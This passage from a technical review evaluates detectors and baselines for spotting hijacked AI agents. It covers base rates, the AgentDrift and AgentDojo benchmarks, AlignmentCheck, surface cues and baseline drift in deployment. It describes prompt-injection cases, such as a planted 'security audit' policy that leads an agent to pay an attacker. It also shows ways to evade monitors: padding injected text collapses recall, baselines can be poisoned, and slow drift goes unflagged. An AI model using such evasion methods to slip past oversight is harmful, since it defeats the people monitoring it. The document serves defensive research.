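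Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. If every ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. A detector that caught both and flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless events would be right in 66% of its alerts. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless events, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alerts would be correct. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits what such systems can do. He also cited research on people who supervise industrial plants, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. At the time, nobody had run such experiments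 with security staff.

The base rate depends on whether the monitor counts runs or tool calls. If 2% of runs are hijacked, each run has six tool calls and each hijacked run has one harmful call, then 0.33% of calls are harmful. A false-positive rate measured per call therefore can't be used in the formula with a base rate measured per run.

Most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which new cases resemble the training cases. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World* that anomaly detection for network intrusions does not fit this assumption. Axelsson had already suspected a related fault in the largest evaluation of his day, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. The detectors' recall fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but their false-alarm rates did not rise. He conjectured that this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the background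 traffic. Such a test favours a detector with too narrow a picture of normal traffic, because the test contains no new, harmless traffic that would set off false alarms.

### What eleven evaluations left out

Abbasi and colleagues checked how eleven works, including TraceAegis, Praetor, Skynet, TrajAD and Zavrak's study, tested detectors of compromised or anomalous agents. In test sets with both good and bad runs, 16.5% to 86.3% of the runs were bad. None of the eleven works varied the share of attacks, and only four reported a measure, such as AUROC, that doesn't depend on a single threshold.

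Tests under new conditions were more common but limited. Eight of the eleven works included a distribution shift, such as Zavrak's unseen tasks or TrajAD's held-out domain. Six had no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only a partial one, for example using anomalies but no benign runs from another source. Only Praetor was tested against attackers who adapted to it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes the same limitation in tests of prompt-injection detectors, most of which produce a single score, typically F1, on data held out from the training distribution. The audit used targeted searches without a registered protocol, so it may have missed relevant work.

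### Two benchmarks and six detectors

Abbasi and colleagues ran their own tests on AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains: email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Of these, 4,000 are benign, 5,536 are attacked, 1,500 contain an attack that the agent resists and 1,500 are hard negatives, which are harmless but resemble attacks. In one attacked run, a bank customer asks about a loan. A routine fee lookup returns the fee together with a fake policy requiring sensitive information for a "security audit", and the agent registers the attacker's address as a payee. In one hard negative, someone in an email thread asks for a document to be sent to an audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 transfer, but the address belongs to the user's own company and the agent writes only to colleagues.

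*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that really call tools in simulated software for office work, Slack, travel and banking. It has 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. After a run, a program checks the state of the simulated accounts and files to determine whether each goal was met. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

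Abbasi and colleagues compared six detectors on recorded AgentDojo runs by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 392 runs without an attack and 2,294 in which the attacker succeeded, and set aside 4,987 in which the attack failed.

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten measurements, such as run length, share of calls that change data, and length of observations |
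| Combined model | The same measurements and a count of calls to each tool |
| Sequence model | The same measurements and the order of the tools |
| Step-embedding model | Tool names, arguments and observations, in a design copied from DriftNet |
| Word model | Weighted counts of the words and word pairs in every step |
| AlignmentCheck | The request, tool names and arguments, but no observations |

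The behaviour, combined and word models are logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total to a probability. The sequence model is a gated recurrent unit. The researchers ran AlignmentCheck without further training, once with Llama 3.3 70B and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

They fixed every threshold without looking at test data. For the trained detectors, the threshold was the score that 80% of the attacked training runs reached. For AlignmentCheck, they mainly used its released rule, which flags a run if the model objects to any step. Choosing a threshold in advance is stricter than common practice. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, sets its 1% false-positive threshold on the same benign data it tests on and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

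### High AUROC, mostly false alerts

The next table shows the results on AgentDrift when the training and test runs came from the same mixture. The figures for precision and alerts are based on the assumption that 2% of runs are attacked.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
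| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| Word model | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | at least 0.771 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 324 |

The figures in the worked example come from the combined model, which ranks an attacked run above a good one 88% of the time. But at this base rate there are 49 good runs for each attacked one. Even with the sequence model, which has an AUROC of 0.936, about three in four alerts would be false. That model also caught only 68% of attacks at a threshold that should have caught 80%. The word model flagged none of the 825 good runs, so the test gives only a lower bound on its precision. The step-embedding model did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, though both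 scores depend on how AgentDrift was made.

Precision at one threshold might simply reflect a bad threshold. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also averaged precision over all thresholds, weighting each by the recall it adds:

average precision at π = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · P(Rₖ, Fₖ; π)

A random score gets about 0.02 when π is 2%. The combined model got 0.232 and the sequence model 0.382. This method keeps all 831 attacked test runs and changes only their weight. Discarding attacks until they make up 2% of the test set would leave about 17 of them beside 825 good runs. An earlier version of the study did this, and its confidence interval for the combined model was about two and a half times as wide.

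Precision also depends on what the good runs are like. The combined model flagged 11.8% of benign runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. If hard negatives make up a share m of the good runs, then

F = (1 − m) × 0.118 + m × 0.387

In the test set m was 27% and precision was 0.076. Precision would be 0.117 if there were no hard negatives, and 0.039 if every benign case were one. Halving the base rate to 1% also gives 0.039, so a workload that looks unusually suspicious can lower precision as much as halving the attack rate. Precision may be much closer to 0.039 for a payments team whose ordinary mail is full of transfers and audit requests than for a travel desk.

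Hard negatives fool language models as well. In *AgentDrift*, the model that generated the data also reviewed it, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because they looked suspicious. A manual check of 1,200 runs found 99.6% of the labels correct. Still, deliberately difficult cases can show that a detector is easily fooled without showing how often that will happen. *PIDS-Bench* states that its stress tests are not meant as estimates of false-positive rates in deployment.

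The mix of attacks matters for the same reason. *AgentDrift* includes a crude detector based on six surface features, such as whether an email goes outside the company. It caught 88.0% of runs in which every step after the injection served the attacker, but only 8.2% of runs in which the agent obeyed for a step or two and then recovered. It also flagged about 10.8% of good runs. With a 2% base rate, its precision would be 0.14 if the agent never recovered in any attack and 0.015 if it always did. In the second case, a flagged run would be slightly less likely to be hijacked than a run picked at random.

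The combined model flagged 21.8% of resisted attacks. A team that wants to undo damage would count these as false alerts, but a team that wants to find the document carrying the injection might find them useful. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate for each kind of good run, so that a company can apply its own mix of runs and its own definition of a false alert.

### When tools are new

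Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in a test set whose tool appeared in the benign training runs:

κ = (test calls to known tools) / (all test calls)

If the training runs used only search_mail, read_file and send_email, then the four-step invoice run has a coverage of 3/4, because query_orders is new.

New tasks alone did little harm to detection. When Abbasi and colleagues held out whole tasks, the combined model's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the sequence model's fell by 0.020, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Holding out the invented users and companies also made no clear difference. All the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so coverage stayed at 100%, which may explain why Zavrak found a large fall on unseen tasks and Abbasi and colleagues did not. A detector that only counted tool calls scored 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on familiar ones.

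The researchers then hid a random share of tool names at test time and left everything else in the runs unchanged. As coverage fell from 100% to 77.5%, 48.3%, 22.5% and zero, the combined model's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.853, 0.825, 0.800 and 0.787. The behaviour model, which doesn't use tool names, stayed at 0.830. The two were about level when half the calls went to unfamiliar tools, and at lower coverage the behaviour model did better. The sequence model started well ahead of the combined model but fell behind it as coverage dropped.

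In a harder test, the researchers trained on four domains and tested on the fifth, where all the tools were new. The last column gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five held-out domains.

| Detector | All tools known | All tool names hidden | Domain held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.739–0.862 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.639–0.736 |
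| Sequence model with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.747–0.870 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 0.765 | 0.829–0.925 |

The sequence model scored higher than the behaviour model on the ordinary test but did worse in all five new domains, so a developer who relied on the ordinary test score would have chosen the wrong one for those domains. AlignmentCheck relies on the meaning of names, so it lost accuracy when they were hidden. It did not have this problem in new domains, where the names are still readable.

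The reversal happened because the new domain produced inputs that did not occur in training. The combined model standardises each tool count by subtracting its training average. Suppose agents call search_mail 0.5 times per run on average. A run without that call has a negative value for it, and if the model has learned that search_mail is a sign of ordinary work, its absence counts as evidence of an attack. A run that uses only new tools lacks every tool call the model associates with ordinary work and every one it associates with attacks. The net effect was to raise the run's log-odds of being an attack by 1.65 to 1.90, which multiplies the odds by five to seven. This increase is the same for every run in the new domain, so it causes false alarms but doesn't change how the runs are ranked. The ranking got worse because it depended only on the ten behavioural measurements, with weights that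 the model had fitted for use alongside the tool counts.

The sequence model has a special input for "unknown tool", but no training run used that input, so the model never learned how to handle it. In new domains, this raised the average log-odds of good runs by 6.5.

Dropout, which hides some inputs during training, largely fixed the problem. The researchers replaced each tool in the training runs with "unknown" 20% of the time, so the sequence model learned to work without it. With every tool name hidden at test time, the model's AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794. As coverage fell, its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, whereas the original model's rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The retrained model performed no worse on familiar tools, but it still trailed the much simpler behaviour model in every held-out domain. After a similar change, the combined model performed nearly the same as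 the behaviour model.

This test is more extreme than most companies will face, because AgentDrift's domains have no tools in common. When the researchers held out one suite of AgentDojo at a time, the combined model did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour model. The AgentDrift result is therefore good evidence that untrained inputs can reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence of how often they will.

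### Why thresholds failed anyway

The step-embedding model has no such untrained input, because its text encoder maps a new tool's name into a space it already covers. The model ranked runs well in all five held-out domains, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.959, but its threshold still failed. In medicine, coding and web browsing, the log-odds of good runs were 5.2 to 7.4 higher than in training, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 10.6% would limit precision to 0.16 if 2% of runs were attacked. In banking and email, the shift was in the opposite direction, and recall fell to 34.5% and 62.0%.

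A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a useless threshold, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose good runs score 1 and 2, bad runs score 5 and 6, and the threshold is 4. If a new domain adds 4 to every score, bad runs still score higher than good ones, but every run now exceeds the threshold. The researchers found that when copies of the sequence model differed only in their random starting point, some gave too many alerts on a new domain and others gave too few.

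An operator without labels could try to reset the threshold by scoring some new runs and choosing the value that flags the same share of runs as before. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 runs from each new domain, and the combined model's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. When they tried it at a 2% attack rate, the sequence model's recall fell to 12–27%. Resetting the threshold controls the number of alerts, but a detector that now ranks runs badly will still flag the wrong ones.

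### Detectors that did not transfer

The researchers next trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and coverage was 7.5%. A poor score could mean that the detectors failed to transfer or that no detector could detect these attacks from the inputs provided. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also trained the same detector designs on AgentDojo itself and tested them on different user tasks.

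| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. At its training threshold, the combined model flagged 22.4% of good AgentDojo runs and 22.5% of compromised ones. The right-hand column shows that the inputs contained usable information, at least for the last three designs. The behaviour model was mediocre even on the benchmark it was trained on, so its failure is partly due to the weakness of its ten measurements.

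The home scores also have a weakness, because splitting runs by user task lets the same attacker goals appear in both training and test runs. When the researchers split by goal instead, the scores of the three detectors that don't read text fell to between 0.645 and 0.719. These detectors had apparently learned what particular goals look like in a log, such as a payment to a certain kind of recipient, more than what hijacking looks like in general.

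The choice of good runs also affected the transfer scores. When the researchers counted the 4,987 failed attacks as good runs, AUROC rose to between 0.572 and 0.645 without any change to the detectors. The AgentDrift models happened to score failed attacks lower than ordinary runs, so adding thousands of them raised AUROC without making the models any better at separating hijacked runs from runs nobody had attacked.

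### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature that separates good runs from bad ones in one dataset but has little to do with the behaviour of interest. On AgentDrift, the word model's strongest sign of a good run was the token "2026", which appeared in 74.2% of benign training runs, 84.8% of resisted attacks and 4.6% of successful attacks. Mentioning the year doesn't make an agent safer, but the model that generated the data followed a different template for each category, and the templates differed in many such details. Removing names or digits changed AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other cues remained.

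The likely source, based on the dataset's documentation, is the prompts used to generate it. Each category had its own prompt with one worked example, and the generator copied patterns from that example. According to *AgentDrift*, 28.9% of the planted texts name an address at the same fictitious domain, ext-audit.com, and 75.3% of the hard negatives mention $5,000. *AgentDrift* recommends hiding such domains and amounts during tests, but the results above suggest that this would not be enough.

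AgentDojo has a simpler cue, which is a set of five fixed phrases from its attack templates. They occur in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the benign ones, so searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. They also occur in 94.7% of the failed attacks, so the search detects attempts but doesn't show whether the agent obeyed. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned against treating AgentDojo as a fixed set of attacks, and designed it so that others could add new ones, but recordings of old runs contain only the attacks used at the time.

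This explains why the word model was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark but useless when tested on the other. It had learned one benchmark's templates, and the other benchmark used different ones. At its AgentDrift threshold, it flagged no AgentDojo runs.

An attacker can also manipulate some cues, such as length, by changing the part of the agent's input that the attacker writes. The behaviour model relied heavily on the length of observations, which in AgentDrift are shorter on average in attacked runs. Even the harmless steps of those runs are short, so the difference probably comes from the generator. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the combined model's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, the sequence model's from 68.2% to zero and the step-embedding model's from 79.6% to 53.1%. They changed only the logs, so it is unknown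 whether the padded instructions would still have fooled an agent. On AgentDojo, observations were slightly longer in attacked runs, and padding made the combined model a little more likely to catch the attack.

Classifiers of malicious prompts also do worse on sources absent from their training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models using 18 datasets. With one of those models, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when each test dataset was absent from training. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt, and a separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Reweighting the data and other standard corrections did not close the gap. Across four language models, the gaps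 ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The gaps between home and transfer scores for agent detectors were larger, at 26 to 48 points, but those detectors were also tested with new tools and a different definition of an attack.

### Why AlignmentCheck transferred

AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It hadn't learned AgentDrift's templates, and it never receives observations, so the wording and length of the planted text can't affect it directly. It also applies the same test on every benchmark, which is whether an action serves the user's request. For example, paying a stranger doesn't serve a request to summarise a calendar, whatever the tool is called. Abbasi and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the results, but their tests don't isolate it. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have improved it with those tasks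 in mind, so 0.930 could be too high.

Good ranking again did not guarantee useful alerts.

| Model behind AlignmentCheck | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

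On AgentDojo the two models had almost the same AUROC and recall, but Llama raised between four and five times as many false alarms as Claude. The released rule flags a run after a single objection, so a model that objects a little too readily will flag many good runs even if it objects more often to bad ones. Claude's precision of 0.320 is based on about 15 flagged runs out of 392, with a 95% interval of 0.203 to 0.591. Some of Claude's false alarms came from missing answers, which the released software counts as flags. Claude declined to answer 174 times on AgentDojo, and without these cases its false-positive rate was 2.8%.

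The order reversed on AgentDrift, where Claude raised more false alarms than Llama. A Llama 3.3 70B model wrote AgentDrift, so the similarity to its own style may have helped Llama there, though the two models also differ in general ability. The better judge on one benchmark may not be the better judge on another, or on a company's own runs.

AlignmentCheck distinguished failed attacks from successful ones fairly well. It flagged 21.2% of the failed AgentDojo attacks with Llama and 6.3% with Claude, compared with 30.8% for the word model trained on AgentDojo. This fits its design, since an agent that ignores a planted instruction usually takes no action for the monitor to flag.

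### One pair of benchmarks

Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference between the benchmarks caused the failed transfer, because almost everything changed at once.

| | AgentDrift | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the runs | One model wrote each run, including the tool results | Five models used simulated software |
| Meaning of "attacked" | At least one step serves the attacker | The attacker's goal was reached |
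| Attack text | Written by the generator, with recurring habits | A few fixed templates |
| Tools | 103, separate for each domain | 67, of which 7 are in AgentDrift |
| Good runs in the main test | 600 benign runs and 225 hard negatives | 392 runs without an attack |

The AgentDojo sample is also unbalanced. GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the compromised runs, though reweighting the models to match the benign runs left the combined model at chance. Dropping runs with fewer than two tool calls removed 236 of 628 benign runs but only 70 compromised ones. Run length alone separates the remaining benign and compromised runs with an AUROC of 0.675, so the filter affects what a detector has to distinguish. In 101 compromised runs, the attacker only wanted to stop the agent from working. AgentDojo counts such an attack as successful whenever the user's task is left unfinished, so some of these agents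 may have failed for ordinary reasons.

The study went only from synthetic runs to recorded ones and included no attacker who adapted to the detectors. Its step-embedding model is a reconstruction of DriftNet, whose code was not public, so the failure doesn't prove that the original would fail. The researchers had seen earlier versions of most results before they settled the final analysis. They fixed their predictions beforehand only for AlignmentCheck. They expected its precision at a 2% attack rate to stay clearly below one half on both benchmarks. This held for Llama but not for Claude on AgentDojo, where the interval reaches 0.591.

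Finding the cause would require pairs of benchmarks that differ in only one respect. For example, researchers could keep AgentDojo's tasks, tools and agents and rewrite only its attack phrases. If a detector trained on the old phrases then failed, the change in wording would be the cause. If it still worked, the cause would more likely be the tools, the labels or the synthetic runs.

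## Choosing and maintaining the baseline in deployment

A company has to build its baseline from its own agents' runs rather than from a public benchmark, because Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors trained on one benchmark ranked another's runs no better than chance. It must then decide whose runs to include, how far back to go, who checks them and what should trigger a refit of the normality model on newer runs.

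### Whose runs to include

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends a separate baseline for each agent. According to its *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, an agent that answers questions from documents and an agent that writes code behave so differently that shared thresholds lead to false alarms or missed anomalies. AWS also suggests using different measurements for different agents, such as outgoing emails and lookups across customers for a support agent, and commands executed for a coding agent.

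A baseline can also cover one user, one type of task or the whole organisation. A user's baseline may reveal that somebody else has taken over the account, and a task's baseline may reveal an action that doesn't suit the request. A new agent can be compared with the organisation's baseline from its first day, but that baseline can hide abnormal behaviour in one team, as when a hijacked support agent's exports looked normal because the data team routinely exported data.

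Narrower baselines take longer to collect enough data. Suppose a company has 40 agents that each do eight types of task, with 10,000 runs a week split evenly across agents and tasks. Each agent has 250 runs a week, and each combination of agent and task has about 31. A conformal monitor with a 1% false-positive limit needs at least 99 calibration runs before it can raise any alert, so the narrowest baseline would take more than three weeks to become usable, not counting the runs needed to fit the model. A company could start with a broad baseline and switch to narrower ones as runs accumulate, though the same run might be classified differently after a switch.

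### How far back to go

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before turning on detection. After that, AWS advises using a rolling window in which new runs replace old ones. The window should be a week for agents that developers are still changing and a month or more for stable ones. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

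A four-week baseline is long enough to show that Mondays are busy, but it has only about an 8% chance of including a task that happens one day a year. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* gives a human example from a healthcare security leader, whose authorised users might log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that keeps only a short history would flag each return as suspicious.

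Keeping last year's audit runs in the baseline helps only if the agent still works as it did then. By the next annual audit, the company may have changed the model, the prompt and many of the tools. It could instead run the audit in a test environment shortly before the real one and add those runs to the baseline, provided someone knows the audit is coming.

### Who checks the runs

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, proposed a formal procedure for banks to set a baseline, which they call the Golden Path. It is the average embedding of an agent's stated reasoning over a set of approved runs. The test prompts must cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and known attacks, and the runs must not vary too much. The highest-risk agents need at least 500 runs, and the lowest-risk ones need 50. People must also review at least 10% of the runs and judge the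 reasoning acceptable.

Reviewing 10% of runs can catch common faults but often misses rare ones. If five of 500 runs are bad and reviewers read 50 at random, they have a 59% chance of seeing no bad runs. The reviewers also read the agent's stated reasoning, which may not match what led to its actions.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also found that a common shortcut can ruin the threshold. Their monitor measures drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the baseline average and the average of the latest runs. With 500 baseline runs and 100 recent ones, the typical drift score of a healthy agent is proportional to

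1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

The shortcut estimates this ordinary drift by splitting the baseline in half and comparing the halves, which gives

1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

The threshold then comes out too low. In the simulation, about 90% of healthy high-risk agents raised an alert, although the target was 5%. Repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline, to match the real comparison, fixed this, and the monitor then passed all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven drifting ones. The drift was large, though, with scores 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The "agents" were also artificial vectors, so the simulation supports the statistical method but provides no evidence about real agents.

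Many companies have not yet established a baseline for their agents. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees for a report that IT Brew covered in November 2026. Nearly half said they were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents. According to Help Net Security, about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective. About half had baselines for agents, while 76.2% had them for user sign-ins. Abnormal AI benefits if companies think they need help, and its survey recorded opinions without testing whether the confident organisations could detect a bad run.

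Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that whoever is responsible for an agent should define its normal behaviour. That person probably knows the work best, but may also tolerate shortcuts that make the agent look productive. A reviewer from outside their team would reduce this risk.

### Upgrades, new tools and seasonal work

AWS lists model updates, revised prompts, new tools and new data sources as changes that can introduce new failures. A company makes most of these changes itself, so it knows when to refit the baseline. Model updates are harder to track. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers change a model's weights and safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice,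 two months apart, under the same model name. In the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent whenever its model version changes, discard its baseline, and readmit it only after new validation runs. They treat changes to the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, similarly. This is safe but expensive, and it works only if the company learns of the change. Running a fixed set of test tasks every week would help reveal unannounced updates.

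A detector can still work after the agent's model is upgraded. The one that Liu and colleagues trained did only slightly worse on an agent model it had never seen. But in *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, neither the signals nor the threshold carried over between two agents. One agent tended to fail by repeating itself, so repetition was a good warning sign. The other produced clean-looking runs but misreported the results, and the best sign was the amount of text it wrote. *CURA* therefore recommends recalibrating on each agent's successful runs.

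A new tool can make new runs look strange, and it can also make old limits too loose. Suppose an agent looks up customers one at a time, usually making 20 calls per run, and the monitor's limit is three times that, or 60 calls. A new tool that looks up several customers at once then cuts the usual number of calls to five. The old limit is now 12 times the normal level, so a runaway loop can go much further beyond normal before triggering the monitor.

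*MCPShield* (2026), a defence for agents that use outside tool servers, is designed not to penalise a server just for behaving in new ways. A language model compares a baseline window of the server's behaviour with a recent one and scores the drift from 1 to 5. It is instructed that new domains or changes in the number of tools can be benign. A change counts against the server if it comes with risky behaviour or contradicts the server's declared purpose, so the check depends on that declaration being accurate.

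The table shows how these changes affect each choice.

| Choice | Model upgrade | New tool | Seasonal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's runs | The baseline describes the old model | Every call to the tool looks new | The agent may have no past example |
| One user's runs | Every user's baseline ages at once | The tool looks new until this user needs it | Past examples exist only if this user did the task before |
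| One task type's runs | The effect depends on how the new model does this task | Only tasks that use the tool change | The task needs its own baseline, with few runs |
| The organisation's runs | Agents on the old model can mask the change | One busy team can make the tool look normal for everyone | The task stays rare, so it keeps raising alerts |
| Period | Only runs after the upgrade are current | Only runs after the launch contain the tool | A four-week window usually misses an annual task |
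| Reviewer | Compares both models on the same tasks | Decides which uses are legitimate | Confirms that the task was due |
| Refit trigger | A version change or a shift in test results | A change to the list of tools | A date in the company's calendar |

Refitting can also break a monitor that was working. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, proposes testing every update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh set with shifted conditions. It measures the share of cases x whose outcome changes between versions t and t + 1:

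D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

For a monitor, g could be the verdict on a stored run. Suppose a refit changes 30 verdicts out of 2,000, so D is 1.5%. Of those changes, 25 might remove false alarms while the other five let known attacks pass. D doesn't separate the improvements from the failures, but comparing the verdicts identifies the 30 runs for a reviewer to read.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) builds a similar check into its drift detector. Users mark alerts as true or false, the software proposes a new set of reference examples, and an evaluation compares the new set with the old one so that a decline doesn't go unnoticed. But users label only alerts, so this feedback can correct false alarms much more easily than misses.

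### Misconduct that looks normal

If agents misbehave while a company collects its baseline, the monitor will treat that misconduct as normal. A few such runs can be enough. Suppose a conformal monitor has 999 calibration runs and raises an alert when the p-value is at most 0.01. If nine of those runs contain a certain theft and get the highest scores, a later theft with the same score has a p-value of (9 + 1)/1,000, or 0.010, and raises an alert. If ten runs contain it, the p-value is 0.011, and the monitor won't flag it.

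If an agent can succeed by cheating, keeping only successful runs, as Naagarajan and Streif did, leaves the cheating runs in the baseline and may make them a larger share of it.

An attacker can also plant misleading data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) cites an earlier result that, when a detector keeps all past data, the number of points an attacker must plant grows exponentially with the intended effect. But keeping old data also makes the detector slower to adjust to legitimate change.

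Frequent refitting creates the opposite risk, because the baseline can shift along with an agent that is gradually getting worse. Suppose an agent's rate of table exports rises by 10% a month, and a monitor raises an alert if the rate is more than 50% above last month's. The monitor never raises an alert, although the rate more than triples in a year. A monitor that kept the original baseline would raise an alert in the fifth month, when the rate was 61% above that baseline.

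Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated this problem with an agent that had six tools. Starting at step 50 of 300, the agent gradually moved from low-risk tools to riskier ones without breaking an explicit rule. The score from a detector with a rolling baseline reached 0.388 at step 261, but this had fallen to 0.270 by the end as the new behaviour entered the detector's history. The score from a monitor with a frozen baseline kept rising and ended at 0.217.

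The two final scores are on different scales because the frozen monitor's score also includes risk ratings for the tools and the depth of delegation between agents. The relevant result is that the rolling score fell while the agent was still drifting. The rolling detector would still have alerted an operator with a threshold of 0.3 before its score fell. Fernandez simulated only unwanted drift, so the test can't measure how many false alarms a frozen baseline would raise about legitimate changes, the problem AWS warns about.

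A company could use a rolling baseline to catch sudden changes and a frozen one to catch gradual changes that add up. When the frozen baseline raises an alert, a reviewer could decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable before updating that baseline. This would take more work than automatic refitting, but it would ensure that a person approves each long-term change in what the monitor treats as normal.

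### Simple limits and layered detection

Some monitors use a few running totals as their picture of normal behaviour. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests these starting limits for each agent or workflow:

| Measurement | Alert level |
|---|---|
| Tokens (units of text processed) in a reasoning loop | 5 times the session average |
| Rate of tool calls | 3 times the baseline |
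| Memory storage | Doubles within an hour |
| Cost of a workflow with several agents | 2 times the historical average |

AWS also recommends a warning at two standard deviations from the expected value and a critical alert at three. These rules can produce very different limits. If an agent averages 20,000 tokens per session with a standard deviation of 2,000, the critical level is 26,000, but the fivefold limit is 100,000. Fixed multiples don't account for how much an agent normally varies, so they suit runaway costs better than subtle changes. Limits based on standard deviation are more sensitive but produce more alerts. If measurements followed a bell curve, a company that checked ten of them daily for each of 40 agents would get about 18 warnings and one critical alert a day from ordinary variation.

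Google's Agent Anomaly Detection adds a language model to this kind of statistical check. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes three layers. The first uses little compute to scan all traffic for unusual sessions, the second uses a language model to examine those sessions in depth, and the third inspects individual tool calls and their parameters if necessary. The system is in private preview, available only to approved customers.

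In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. Nothing fails, and no explicit rule forbids this. The statistical pass flags the number of calls and their repetition. The language model classifies the exchange as systematic scraping and reports a critical case of resource exhaustion with 95% probability. It recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user and checking who may retrieve inventory in bulk.

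The same calls could come from an employee doing the annual stocktake. The language model in the second layer can recognise this only if it has information about the employee's role and assignment. Google is working on a way for customers to define anomalies for their own business, using written descriptions and fixed rules that they can test on past traffic.

The statistical first layer also limits what the language model can find. If it flags 60% of bad sessions and the model recognises 90% of those, overall recall is 54%. The hijacked invoice agent makes just a few calls, so a test of call volume would probably not send its run to the language model. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* does not specify which past sessions define an outlier, or give a recall or false-positive rate. The analysis runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down, so a suspicious call may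 already have happened by the time it is flagged. Developers can still use the findings to block later tool calls.

### Snowflake's flagged sessions

The data company Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that its Dangerous Activity Detection system had flagged in internal data.

| Result of review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
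| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
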